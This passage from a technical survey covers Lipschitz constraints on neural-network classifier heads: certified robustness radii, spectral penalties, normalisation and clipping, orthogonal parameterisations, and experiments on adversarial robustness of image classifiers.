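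Hein and Andriushchenko use a local constant instead. For a distance R around the image, they bound the slope of each gap within that distance and divide the gap by the bound. The certified radius is the smaller of the result and R, since the slope bound applies only within R. With a gap of 3 and a slope of at most 5 within distance 1, the radius is 0.6. If the slope were at most 2, the division would give 1.5, but the certified radius would be 1. They use the R that gives the largest certified radius. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than global ones.

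They also objected to global constants in principle. They argued that an ideal robust classifier has nearly constant logits over large regions and changes sharply between them, so its global constant reflects only the sharp transitions. In reply, *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* takes any finite set of images that a network certifies at radius ε using local constants, and constructs another function that classifies them the same way and certifies them with a single global constant. The new function's score is the distance to the boundary of a nearest-neighbour classifier on those images, divided by ε, so it rises at a steady rate instead of jumping.

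The reply shows that using a global constant need not be a disadvantage on a fixed set of images. It doesn't show that training will find a function for which this holds, as the paper acknowledges, or that the function would do well on new images. A linear head's local and global constants are equal, so the argument matters only for L_Φ.

### Margins without a known Lipschitz constant

Rescaling the logits changes the margin without moving any decision boundary, so the margin alone does not determine an input's distance from the boundary. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that the usual training loss rewards a large gap between logits, but a larger gap does not necessarily put the input farther from the boundary, since the logits may change rapidly near it.

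A finite bound on L may still be too large to be useful. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* reports an upper bound on the order of ten million for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so certifying an image at radius 0.141 would require a margin of more than a million. For a network that the same researchers trained for certification, the bound was 15.8, so a margin of a few units is enough.

Tsuzuku and colleagues examined why the certified radii of a small convolutional network fall short of the smallest successful attack. For the ordinarily trained version, the upper bound on L was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. Replacing that global slope with the steepest slope near each image would have improved the certificates by only another 13%, leaving them a factor of 1.8 below the smallest successful attack. These are estimates, since a search can miss the steepest slope,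 but they suggest that the loose bound causes most of the gap.

They then trained the network to have a larger certified radius by adding √2 · c · L to the logit of every wrong class during training, where c is the desired radius and L is the current upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Training can then reduce the loss by widening the gaps between the correct logit and the others or by lowering L. Scaling up all the logits doesn't help by itself, because the added term grows too. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. For comparison, the median successful attack against the ordinary network had size 0.97. The upper bound L was now only 1.42 times the steepest slope they found.

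The steepest slope found by such a search cannot replace L in a certificate, because it is only a lower bound on L and could make the radius too large.

### Stable answers can be wrong

The certified radius depends on the logits, the class vectors and L_Φ, but not on the correct label. If an image with Φ(x) = (1, 0) belongs to the second class, the three-class head still assigns it to the first, and the certificate proves that every image within 0.0866 of it gets the same wrong answer. Brau and colleagues observe that certifying correctness would require the model to have access to the correct label when it makes the prediction, and that no current method is close to doing this.

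*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* adds an extra output to the classifier for inputs that have no certified answer. In the tighter version, the network takes each rival class's logit and adds ε times the Lipschitz constant of the gap between the winner's logit and that rival's. The largest result is the extra output's logit, and the network abstains if it exceeds the winner's logit. Any other answer is certified to be stable within ε, but it may still be wrong. The extra output is never the correct label during training, so the loss penalises uncertified answers as well as wrong ones.

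Requiring both stability and correctness also limits what any classifier can achieve. If a classifier gives two images different answers and certifies both at radius ε, the images must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise their midpoint would need to have both answers. For handwritten digits, *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* uses radii as large as 1.58. A 3 and an 8 that are less than 3.16 apart therefore cannot both count towards certified accuracy at radius 1.58.

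A large enough change can also turn an image into an example of another class. Hein and Andriushchenko report that fooling their more robust classifiers took changes so large that the correct label changed too. If the certified radius were larger than such a change, the classifier would provably mislabel the changed image.

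## How a head's spectral norm is penalised or capped

Ordinary training sets no limit on the head's spectral norm K, and a certificate that divides by K shrinks as K grows. Methods for controlling K differ in how strictly they limit it. A spectral penalty discourages large norms but does not rule them out. Spectral normalisation and clipping rescale the weights to meet a chosen limit, but they usually rely on an estimate of the current norm. An orthogonal parameterisation can only produce matrices whose singular values are all 1. The Parseval penalty pushes the weights towards such a matrix but does not guarantee that they reach it.

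### Power iteration

Most of these methods need the largest singular value of W at every training step, and power iteration estimates it with little computation. It starts from any vector v of length 1 and takes ‖Wv‖, the factor by which W stretches v, as its estimate. To improve the estimate, it multiplies Wv by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1 and uses that as the new v. Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so v soon lies mostly along the direction that W stretches the most.

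For example, the shifted three-class head W has class vectors (12, 0), (9, √3) and (9, −√3). Starting from v = (0.6, 0.8), Wv is (7.2, 6.79, 4.01), which has length 10.68. Multiplying by the transpose gives (183.6, 4.8), or (0.9997, 0.0261) after rescaling. W stretches this vector by a factor of 17.487, close to the true spectral norm of √306, or 17.493. One round is enough because the squared singular values are 306 and 6, so each round shrinks v's component along the direction with the smaller singular value by a factor of 51 relative to the other component.

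Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) point out in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* that the estimate always approaches the spectral norm from below, since W cannot stretch any vector by more than that norm. Dividing W by the estimate can therefore leave its norm above 1. Dividing the shifted head by 10.68 leaves a norm of 1.64, and dividing it by 17.487 leaves 1.0003.

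They also warn that convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are nearly equal. This affects the accuracy of v more than the estimate of the norm. If the top two values are 10 and 9.9, a v that still mixes their directions gives an estimate of at least 9.9.

A single training step barely changes W, so the v from one step is a good starting point for the next. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) reused v in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* and ran one round per step. They checked the norms of seven convolutional layers whose target was 1. Most stayed within 0.05 of that target, though two were off by more than 0.1 early in training. That is accurate enough to stabilise training, but a certified radius that assumes a norm of 1 is 5% too large if the norm is 1.05.

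### The spectral penalty

Yoshida and Miyato add half a coefficient λ times the squared spectral norm of each weight matrix to the training loss. For a linear head alone, the added term is (λ/2)·σ², where σ is the spectral norm of W. Its gradient is

λ · σ · u vᵀ,

where v is the direction that W stretches most and u is the direction of Wv, both of length 1. The product u vᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of u times the j-th entry of v. Each training step runs one round of power iteration to update σ, u and v, adds this matrix to the ordinary gradient of W, and updates the weights as usual.

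In the shifted head, v is (1, 0), so the first column of σ · u vᵀ is the first column of W, (12, 9, 9), and the second is all zeros. With λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, which Yoshida and Miyato used for some of their networks, in one step the penalty shrinks the first column of W by 0.1%, to (11.988, 8.991, 8.991), and does not change the second. Weight decay with the same coefficient would shrink both columns by 0.1%.

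The extra computation is small. For a head with 512 features and ten classes, multiplying v by W and then the result by W's transpose takes about 10,000 multiplications, as many as running the head on two more examples.

But the penalty doesn't guarantee any particular norm. If a head already classifies all its training data correctly, lengthening the class vectors always lowers the usual loss, so an unpenalised norm keeps growing. With the penalty, the norm settles where the rate at which the loss falls as σ grows equals λσ, and that point depends on the data and the features. Someone who wants a norm of at most 5 has to try several values of λ and measure the norm each one produces.

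### Normalising and clipping

Miyato and colleagues designed spectral normalisation for a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. It keeps a raw matrix W and never uses it directly:

1. At each forward pass, run one round of power iteration on W to get an estimate of its norm.
2. Divide W by the estimate and compute the logits with the result.
3. Work out the gradient with respect to the raw W, taking the division into account, and update W.

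Luo and colleagues class the penalty as explicit regularisation and spectral normalisation as implicit, since normalisation adds nothing to the loss. Miyato and colleagues show that it still adds a term to the gradient. Like the penalty's gradient, this term is a multiple of u vᵀ, but the multiple depends on the current batch instead of a fixed λ. The term usually works against W concentrating on one direction. Multiplying the raw W by a constant doesn't change the normalised matrix, so weight decay on W no longer makes the head smaller and only affects how much each training step changes its direction.

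A norm of 1 can be too small for a classifier. If the features have length 1 and b = 0, the margin cannot exceed √2, so with two classes the top probability cannot exceed 0.80, however clear the case. A scale factor s solves this. The head becomes

s · (W/σ) · h + b,

and its spectral norm is s, up to the error in σ. Setting s = 5 gives a bound of 5. The same factor works for a head that outputs numbers, such as commands to a robot, where s is the largest change in the output per unit of change in the features.

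A freely trained s removes the bound, because s · W/σ can equal any matrix. Miyato and colleagues report that a trainable scale improved their image generators, but s · W/σ is then only another way of writing the weights. To keep a limit of K, one can train a number r and set s = K/(1 + e^(−r)), which lies between 0 and K for every r.

Spectral normalisation also enlarges a matrix whose norm is below the target, whereas clipping leaves it unchanged. After each weight update, Gouk and colleagues multiply W by K/σ only if its norm σ exceeds a limit K. In their image-classification tests, clipping every layer did slightly better than the spectral penalty. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the 19-layer network VGG19 reached 88.98% accuracy with clipping, 87.30% with the penalty and 88.39% with neither. They had expected clipping to do better because Yoshida and Miyato's penalty uses a rearranged version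 of each convolutional layer's weights, whose norm can differ a lot from the layer's true norm. A linear head doesn't have this problem, so these results are poor evidence for preferring clipping there.

Both methods multiply the whole matrix by one number. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (Ebrahimpour Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram, 2024) instead lowers only the singular values above the limit. For a dense layer such as a linear head, it subtracts (σ − K) · u vᵀ, which sets the largest singular value to exactly K and leaves the others unchanged, and repeats if another value is still above K. In training, the paper's FastClip algorithm tracks the top singular value at every step but clips only every 100 steps, so the norm can exceed the limit in between. After each clip, it restarts from a new random v, because the old v may no longer be the direction the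 matrix stretches most.

The choice affects where the decision boundaries lie. The table shows the effect of reducing the shifted head's norm to 5 in one step, without further training. The last row uses a matrix with equal singular values, the kind that the orthogonal methods below produce.

| Treatment of the shifted head | Singular values | Margin at h = (1, 0) | Feature distance to a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
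| None | 17.49 and 2.45 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Multiply the whole matrix by 5/17.49 | 5 and 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Lower only the top singular value | 5 and 2.45 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Make all singular values equal to 5 | 5 and 5 | 0.86 | 0.24 |

Rescaling the whole matrix does not move any decision boundary when b = 0. Lowering only the top singular value halves the distance to the boundary at this h, because it shrinks the first feature's contribution, which favours class one, but not the second's. It can increase the distance at other feature vectors. The features and class vectors would adapt to either treatment during training, so the table shows only that the two treatments differ.

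Gouk and colleagues call their rescaled matrix the closest one that satisfies the limit, while Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues object that rescaling produces a layer that behaves very differently. If W has largest singular value σ and the limit is K, rescaling W and lowering only its singular values above K both change it by σ − K in the spectral norm, which supports the first claim. Lowering only those values changes W less in the Frobenius norm, which lends some support to the objection.

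Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues also compared the methods on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, with a limit of 1 on every convolutional and dense layer. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 95.3% with FastClip, 94.8% with spectral normalisation and 90.0% with Gouk's clipping, compared with 94.8% without any constraint. Under a standard attack, accuracy was 24.5%, 23.5% and 16.1% in the same order, compared with 22.2% for the unconstrained network. The improvements were modest partly because the norms of the batch normalisation layers, which rescale features by learned factors, had increased to compensate. Without those layers, FastClip's attacked accuracy rose to 41.4% and its clean accuracy fell to 92.1%. Because the comparison constrained all the layers together, it can't be used to determine which method is best for a head alone. Gouk's clipping may have done worse partly because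 the limit was fixed at 1, whereas Gouk and colleagues had tuned it.

### Parseval penalties and orthogonal heads

The Parseval penalty, which Brau and colleagues trace to work by Cisse and colleagues in 2017, is

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix, β sets the strength, and the bars here mean the Frobenius norm. It is zero when every singular value is 1 and W has at least as many rows as columns. A head with ten classes and 512 features has too few rows for that, so one can use W Wᵀ − I instead, which is only 10 by 10. The two versions differ by a constant and so have the same gradient.

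Unlike the spectral penalty, this one also raises singular values below 1. With a suitable step size, each gradient step on the penalty alone replaces every singular value σ by σ(3 − σ²)/2. Over four steps, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. Brau and colleagues note that this update is the Björck–Bowie iteration, an established method for finding an orthogonal matrix. They recommend rescaling W first so that its norm is at most 1. Without rescaling, one step would raise the shifted head's top singular value from 17.5 to about 2,650.

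Training trades off the orthogonality penalty against the classification loss, so W ends up nearly but not exactly orthogonal. Like the spectral penalty, the orthogonality penalty gives no strict bound on W's spectral norm.

An exact orthogonal parameterisation trains a matrix of free parameters and computes W from it with a formula that always gives W singular values of 1. One such formula, the Cayley transform, maps a square matrix A whose transpose is −A to (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. If A has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), the result has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is a rotation by 90 degrees. Any optimiser can change the free parameters in any way without breaking the constraint. After training, W can be computed once and stored, so predictions take no more computation than with an ordinary head.

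If a head has fewer classes than features, its weight matrix W can be constrained using the Cholesky decomposition, which writes W Wᵀ as L Lᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal. Multiplying W by the inverse of L gives perpendicular rows of length 1. For class vectors (3, 0) and (4, 1), L also has rows (3, 0) and (4, 1), and the new class vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is a large change, as the angle between the vectors grows from 14 to 90 degrees. The computation grows with the cube of the number of classes, so it is trivial for ten classes but not for tens of thousands.

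This is one of five methods in the PyTorch library that Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) describe in *Orthogonium*. The library provides a direct replacement for PyTorch's standard linear layer and also offers spectral normalisation, either on its own or as a preparatory step. Its Cholesky method adds a small constant to the diagonal of W Wᵀ to keep the decomposition stable. In exact arithmetic, this makes the singular values slightly less than 1, so the layer's Lipschitz constant stays below 1.

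Exact orthogonality is more restrictive than a cap on the spectral norm. Every class vector must have length 1, and every pair must be √2 apart. Ten classes also need at least ten features, because a space cannot hold more perpendicular vectors than it has dimensions. Singla and colleagues fixed only the lengths, which is less restrictive, but the spectral norm can then reach the square root of the number of classes.

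Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, guarantee a spectral norm of at most 1 without requiring orthogonality. They divide each column i of a free matrix P by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in row i of PᵀP. This needs no iteration, and the proof holds for any P. When the columns of P are perpendicular, as they would be for the shifted head, the result is exactly orthogonal. Training tends towards such matrices because columns that aren't perpendicular are divided by more than necessary, which shrinks the outputs.

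### Checking the finished head

Whichever method limited the norm during training, a singular value decomposition of the stored weights gives its value up to rounding error. For a head with 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, this takes a few billion arithmetic operations, or about a second on an ordinary computer. If the norm is 1.0003 instead of 1, one can use 1.0003 in the certificate or divide both W and b by it, which changes no predicted class. For a ten-class head, computing the norm from the 10-by-10 matrix W Wᵀ is fast enough to do at every training step, so power iteration is unnecessary.

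Gram iteration gives an upper bound on the spectral norm. The squared Frobenius norm of WᵀW is the sum of the fourth powers of W's singular values, so the square root of the Frobenius norm of WᵀW is never below the largest singular value. For the shifted head, this bound is 17.495 and the lower bound from power iteration is 17.487, so the true norm lies between them. Squaring WᵀW and taking the fourth root of the result's Frobenius norm tightens the upper bound.

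Brau and colleagues consider underestimating the norm a real danger for certificates. They cite a formal verification project that found exploitable errors in the reference code for *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. In one demonstration, the code certified a network on 98.42% of the MNIST test set at radius 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on many images.

Boissin and colleagues' library tests every constrained layer by computing its singular values, with tolerances from 0.0001 to 0.005. Through these tests, they found that the original version of one activation function had a Lipschitz constant of √2 instead of the intended 1, because its formula lacked a factor of 1/√2. A decomposition of the head wouldn't have caught this error, since it was in a nonlinear function. A check of the head itself should use the weights as they will run, after any rounding to lower precision.

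### Methods that control something else

Weight decay shrinks every direction, so it limits the spectral norm only loosely, but it needs no power iteration.

A Jacobian penalty acts on the derivative of the logits with respect to the network's input. Yoshida and Miyato describe a version that averages the squared Frobenius norm of this derivative over the training inputs. The derivative is W times the derivative of Φ, so halving W and doubling Φ doesn't reduce the penalty. But the penalty acts only at the inputs where it is evaluated, so the slope can be steep elsewhere. Yoshida and Miyato also thought it took too much computation to be practical. For a linear head, the derivative with respect to the features is W everywhere, so penalising that derivative instead is just weight decay on W.

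Capping the range of the logits limits their size but not how quickly they change. For example, the function 5 · tanh(20h) stays between −5 and 5, but its slope at h = 0 is 100. Conversely, a linear head with norm 0.1 can produce a logit of any size if the feature vector has a large enough norm. Passing each logit z of a linear head through c · tanh(z/c) cannot raise the head's Lipschitz constant, because the slope of that function never exceeds 1. Near z = 0 the slope is close to 1, so the function barely reduces the head's sensitivity there. The function is also increasing, so it doesn't change the predicted class.

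Weight clipping limits the entries of W, rather than its singular values, to the range from −c to c. This caps the spectral norm at c times the square root of the number of entries. For 5,120 entries and c = 0.01, the cap is 0.72. A matrix reaches the cap only if its entries all have magnitude c and its rows are all equal up to sign. Miyato and colleagues criticise the method because, under this limit, a layer achieves a large norm by relying on very few directions.

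### Several layers or random weights

If the head has several linear layers with nonlinearities between them, multiplying the Lipschitz constants of its parts gives only an upper bound on the head's Lipschitz constant. For example, three linear layers separated by ReLUs, each with its spectral norm capped at 2, have a combined Lipschitz constant of at most 8. Consecutive linear layers with no nonlinearity between them can be multiplied into one matrix, whose spectral norm is their exact combined Lipschitz constant.

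Gouk and colleagues object that the spectral penalty adds up the layers' norms, whereas the Lipschitz bound multiplies them. Two layers with norms 4 and 1 have squared norms that sum to 17. Rescaling the norms to 2 and 2 lowers that sum to 8 but leaves their product at 4. With a ReLU between the layers, this rescaling can leave every output unchanged, so a falling penalty doesn't prove that the head has become less sensitive.

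Normalisation layers inside the head need a limit too. After training, a batch normalisation layer multiplies each feature by a learned gain and divides it by a stored standard deviation, so a gain of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01 amplify the feature a hundredfold. Gouk and colleagues therefore clip the gains as well, while Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues can clip the combined norm of a linear layer and its batch normalisation.

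In a Bayesian head, the weights are random variables and each prediction uses one or more random draws of W, so constraining the average matrix doesn't constrain the draws. In an extreme case, W is equally likely to be the original three-class head or its negative. The average matrix then has norm 0, but every draw has norm 2.45. If the weights follow a normal distribution, a draw can have a very large norm however tightly the average is constrained.

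Normalising each draw of the head's weight matrix separately gives every draw the same spectral norm s. The average of the logits over any number of draws then also has Lipschitz constant at most s, because the average change in the logits cannot be larger than the largest change in any one draw. But because each draw is a new matrix, the vector v from the previous draw may be a poor starting point for power iteration. A single round can then badly underestimate the norm, so calculating it exactly for each draw is safer when the head is small enough.

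## Experiments that constrain the head alone or everything but the head

To isolate the effect of constraining the head, one would take two networks with the same feature map, constrain the head of one and attack both. Researchers more often constrain all the layers, or constrain the feature map and leave the head free. The experiment that comes closest to testing the head alone uses a Bayesian head.

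### The same head with and without normalisation

*Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header and its application to resolve semantically proximal classification* (Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues, 2026) replaced the head of a pre-trained vision transformer with two Bayesian linear layers, with a ReLU between them and no constant terms. Each weight has a normal distribution with a learned mean and standard deviation. Each prediction averages the class probabilities from 50 random draws of the weights, and the spread of the winning class's probability over those draws measures the uncertainty.

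The constrained version uses power iteration to estimate a spectral norm for each layer, then divides every mean and standard deviation in the layer by that estimate. The unconstrained version is the same head without the division. The comparison also included the ordinary transformer with a non-random head.

Schäfer and colleagues call their constraint a hard bound and argue that normalising each draw separately would leave the distribution unbounded. This seems backwards, because normally distributed weights can be arbitrarily large unless each draw is normalised. Elsewhere they describe the head as approximately 1-Lipschitz, which is more accurate.

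The experiments used four datasets: brain scans, microscope images of bowel tissue, and photographs of defects in magnetic tiles and in steel. The training sets had between 1,069 and 5,712 images, and each setting ran with five random seeds. One experiment gave up to 15% of the training images wrong labels, either at random or by swapping labels between classes that look alike. The swaps used images whose features, computed by a separate network (ResNet-50), lay close to another class. Random errors lowered accuracy on images with clean labels by about 1.5 points on average across the models, and errors between similar classes lowered it by 6.2 points.

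| Model | Accuracy with original labels (%) | Accuracy with 15% swapped between similar classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 98.5 ± 1.8 | 90.5 ± 2.2 |
| Bayesian head, not normalised | 97.7 ± 1.7 | 90.7 ± 3.2 |
| Bayesian head, normalised, one round of power iteration | 97.7 ± 1.7 | 91.2 ± 3.1 |
| Bayesian head, normalised, five rounds | 97.5 ± 2.0 | 91.3 ± 3.2 |
| Plain transformer with co-teaching | 97.3 ± 1.8 | 92.3 ± 2.6 |

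Normalisation gained 0.5 or 0.6 points, far less than the spread of about 3 points across datasets and seeds. There could still be a small but consistent gain, since pooled averages would hide it. Co-teaching did better without any constraint on the head. It trains two networks side by side, and each picks the examples with the smallest loss for the other to train on, because mislabelled examples tend to have larger losses. Adding co-teaching to the normalised head gave 91.1%.

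Swapped labels also test a Lipschitz constraint only indirectly, because they change the training targets and not the features. The constraint limits how much the head's output can change when the features change.

In the second experiment, Schäfer and colleagues disturbed the test images instead. They added noise, blur and brightness changes at increasing strength, and then tried two attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in many smaller steps, keeping the total change within a limit. The researchers computed both attacks on a ResNet and then tested the transformers on the altered images.

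The two Bayesian heads had almost the same accuracy under all three kinds of disturbance. Noise, blur and similar corruption lowered their accuracy by about 27%, while the plain transformer lost the least, about 18%. Normalisation mainly made the uncertainty estimates vary much less between seeds and datasets.

We expect the accuracies to be close. Because the head has no constant terms, dividing any draw's two weight matrices by positive numbers only rescales its logits, so the same class keeps the largest logit. Normalisation can therefore change accuracy only by affecting training or the average of the 50 sets of probabilities. More uniformly scaled logits might also explain the steadier uncertainty estimates.

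The attacks were a weak test of the head because they followed the gradients of a different network. They were not designed to target the feature directions that this head amplifies most, which are the directions the constraint limits.

Schäfer and colleagues say in their abstract that the evaluation demonstrates robustness "in realistic high-noise and attack scenarios". Their results support the claim that normalisation makes uncertainty estimates steadier, but not that it improves accuracy under attack. They also report in the abstract that their method, which combines the head's uncertainty with the labels of each image's nearest neighbours in feature space, found more than 93% of the mislabelled images when 15% of labels were wrong. They compared this method with each ingredient used alone, but not with the same combination using an unnormalised head, so the result doesn't show whether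 the constraint helped.

They did compare how well the two heads estimate the share of wrong labels in a dataset, and the results were mixed. Estimates based on the model's confidence came within two percentage points of the truth 53% of the time with one round of normalisation and 46% of the time without it. Estimates based on the spread over draws did so 43% of the time with normalisation and 47% without.

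Schäfer and colleagues also want the uncertainty to grow as an input moves away from the training data. This requires a backbone that keeps different inputs apart. No constraint on the head can ensure this, and they assume that pre-training does.

### Penalising every layer except the head

Yang and colleagues tested whether a spectral penalty works better when it excludes the head. They trained networks with the penalty on all layers, on all layers except the head, and on no layers, but they did not train one with the penalty on the head alone.

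They leave out the head because of their lower bound on the adversarial distance, the size of the smallest change to an input that makes the network misclassify it. The bound falls as the steepest slope of the feature map near that input grows, and it depends on the directions of the head's weights but not on their overall size.

The penalty is only loosely related to this bound, so a lower penalty doesn't guarantee a larger bound. Yang and colleagues replace the steepest slope near x with the slope at x itself, then with the product of the hidden layers' spectral norms, and finally with a sum of squares, which is easier to train with.

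They also show, in an idealised case, that a head learns good directions without a penalty. Suppose each class has one training example, and the feature vectors have length 1 and are as far apart as possible. If the head's weights start very small, gradient descent turns each class vector towards the features of its own class. Each decision boundary then lies halfway between the features of two classes, so moving it away from one would bring it closer to the other.

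The three-class head has this arrangement if the classes' features are (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). The features are 1.73 apart, and each is 0.87 from the nearest tie. A constraint could make this head less confident, but it could not increase the smallest distance to a tie. A trained network's features only approximate this arrangement, so the argument is suggestive at best for real networks.

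Yang and colleagues measured adversarial distances with the Tangent Attack, which needs only the network's predicted class. It starts from a noisy copy of the image that the network misclassifies and searches along the line back to the original until it reaches the decision boundary. It then estimates the direction of the boundary from the predictions at nearby points, uses it to find a closer boundary point, and repeats these two steps 40 times. The result is an upper bound on the true distance, since a better search might find a closer point.

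On the four-point task, every network classified all four points correctly. Penalizing only the feature layer moved the decision boundaries further from the points, while penalizing both layers barely moved them. This fits the earlier finding that the two-layer penalty mostly shrank the head. The head grew without a penalty on it, but shifting scale between the layers can't explain why the boundaries moved.

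The result was similar for a network with one hidden layer trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. Both penalties slightly lowered accuracy, but the one that left out the head lowered it less and increased the adversarial distance more. Yang and colleagues then discarded the heads and fitted new ones to the frozen features with a standard procedure. The features trained with the penalty that left out the head still gave the largest distances, this time with no loss of accuracy compared with the unpenalised network. This is the study's best evidence that the benefit lies in the features, because all the new heads were fitted in the same way.

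The difference nearly disappeared in ResNet-18, a deeper network, which is unsurprising because the head is one of about 18 layers there but one of two in the small networks. On CIFAR-10, both penalties improved ResNet-18's accuracy and adversarial distance, and leaving out the head perhaps gave a marginally larger distance. Most of the gain came from images that had been close to a decision boundary. When Yang and colleagues trained the features without labels and added a head later, the penalty on the features improved the average distance only slightly.

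The transfer experiments are most relevant to someone who starts from a pre-trained backbone. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with or without a penalty on its hidden layers. They then gave it a new head and fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10, with or without further penalties. All versions reached about 96% accuracy. The penalty during pre-training clearly increased adversarial distances, but adding a penalty during fine-tuning usually reduced them. The best network had a penalty during pre-training and none afterwards. On three other datasets (dogs, flowers and indoor scenes), the penalty during pre-training increased the average distance by at least 10% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points.

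This is discouraging for anyone who plans to add a constraint only during fine-tuning. But no fine-tuning run penalised the head alone, so it doesn't show that constraining a new head is harmful. The comparisons on the small networks also used the same penalty coefficient whether or not the penalty included the head, and tuning it separately for each case might have narrowed the gap.

### Robust networks with large norms

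A network can resist attacks without having small layer norms. In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Liang and Huang trained four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with three versions of adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. The resulting networks were far more robust than ordinary ones, but their layer norms were comparable or larger. The norms were especially large in ResNet-18 and SENet-18. The norm used is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of a layer's matrix, which suits attacks that limit the change to each pixel value.

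They also tried shrinking the norms of ordinary networks. The table shows some results for two of the networks. The attack was AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and could change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range.

| Treatment of all layers | ResNet-18, clean (%) | ResNet-18, attacked (%) | VGG-11, clean (%) | VGG-11, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 37.0 | 90.4 | 60.2 |
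| Singular values clipped at 1.5 | 94.2 | 43.2 | 90.0 | 54.1 |
| Singular values clipped at 0.5 | 93.6 | 35.2 | 87.6 | 48.8 |
| Strongest weight decay | 94.3 | 28.2 | 91.6 | 56.3 |

Liang and Huang conclude that shrinking the norms can slightly hurt robustness. That is reasonable for the strongest settings, but moderate clipping raised ResNet-18's accuracy under attack by six points and lowered VGG-11's by the same amount. These changes are small compared with the effect of a stronger attack. When the attack could change each pixel value by 4/255, the networks classified almost no images correctly, with or without a norm penalty.

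They argue theoretically that large layer norms need not make the whole network sensitive, and that a sensitive network need not be sensitive near the data. For the first claim, they prove that a ReLU network can have layers with arbitrarily large norms and still have Lipschitz constant 0. For example, suppose the first layer maps a number x to ReLU(cx) and ReLU(−cx) for some positive c, and the second layer adds these, multiplies the sum by −c and applies another ReLU. The sum is never negative, so multiplying it by −c gives at most zero, and the last ReLU always outputs zero, however large c is.

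For the second part, they prove that if the classes are more than 2ε apart, some network classifies every input correctly under every change up to ε. They also prove that such a network can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant, because its steep slopes can lie between the classes, where there are no data. Hein and Andriushchenko made a similar objection to global constants.

The norms of a network's layers give only an upper bound on its sensitivity, so a network with large norms may or may not be robust. Liang and Huang's results do not contradict a certificate based on a small bound and a large margin, and they did not design their norm penalties to produce one.

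This reply supports the use of certificates, but not the common practice of adding a norm penalty and expecting it to make the network robust. Liang and Huang's experiments are fairly strong evidence against that practice.

They also attacked a network with orthogonal layers, from earlier work on Lipschitz constraints, and found that its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 8.4%. The best methods of the time, which used adversarial training, kept about 59.5%. But the attack could change each of 3,072 pixel values by 8/255, so the total change could have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, about twelve times the radius of 0.141 at which Singla and colleagues report certified accuracy. The test therefore provides little evidence about robustness at such smaller radii.

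### Different heads on the same features

In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) trained small convolutional networks with and without a Lipschitz penalty on the feature map, froze them, and compared three heads on each. The first was the linear head from the original training. The second was a linear support vector machine, which is trained to separate the classes by a wide margin. The third was a prototype head, which learns example images called prototypes and assigns each input to the class of the prototype with the nearest features.

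With the prototype head, if the nearest prototype of the predicted class is at distance d₁ and the nearest prototype of any other class is at distance d₂, the prediction can't change until the features move by at least (d₂ − d₁)/2. Dividing this distance by the feature map's Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius for the input, as with any other head.

But the training method doesn't guarantee a Lipschitz constant. For each training image x, it adds random noise to get a neighbour y and penalises the network if ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖ exceeds L · ‖x − y‖, with a target L of 0.032. In the trained networks, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 exceeded that limit. Random noise also rarely points in the direction the network amplifies most, as Szegedy and colleagues' experiment with noise suggests. Khan and colleagues therefore describe the robustness they measured as empirical,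 not certified.

Their attacks were white-box, so the attacker could use the network's weights and gradients. On MNIST, when PGD could change each pixel value by up to 0.2, the prototype head on penalised features kept about 53% accuracy, while all three heads on ordinary features fell to nearly zero. A third attack, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that succeeds. The penalty on the features raised the average size of that change from 0.91 to 1.79 for both linear heads and from 1.57 to 2.93 for the prototype head.

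On harder images the benefit was much smaller. For the prototype head on CIFAR-10, the smallest successful change averaged 0.194 with or without the penalty. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it rose from 0.387 to 0.414 with the penalty, a difference within one standard deviation. Both linear heads did better with penalised features under weak attacks, but this advantage faded as the attacks grew stronger.

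The choice of head also mattered. On ordinary features, the prototype head was the most robust of the three under FGSM on every dataset. Its built-in limit on sensitivity can't explain this result. The limit is that moving the features by some distance changes their distance to a prototype by at most that much.

To see why, expand the squared distance from h to a prototype with features p:

‖h − p‖² = ‖h‖² − 2p · h + ‖p‖².

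The term ‖h‖² is the same for every class, so the nearest prototype belongs to the class with the largest 2p · h − ‖p‖². This is a linear head with class vector 2p and constant −‖p‖². Prototypes at (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2) give the three-class head, with a constant of −1 added to every logit. Khan and colleagues used one prototype per class, so their prototype head has the same kind of boundary as the other two heads. Either training placed its boundaries better, or the attacks worked less well against it.

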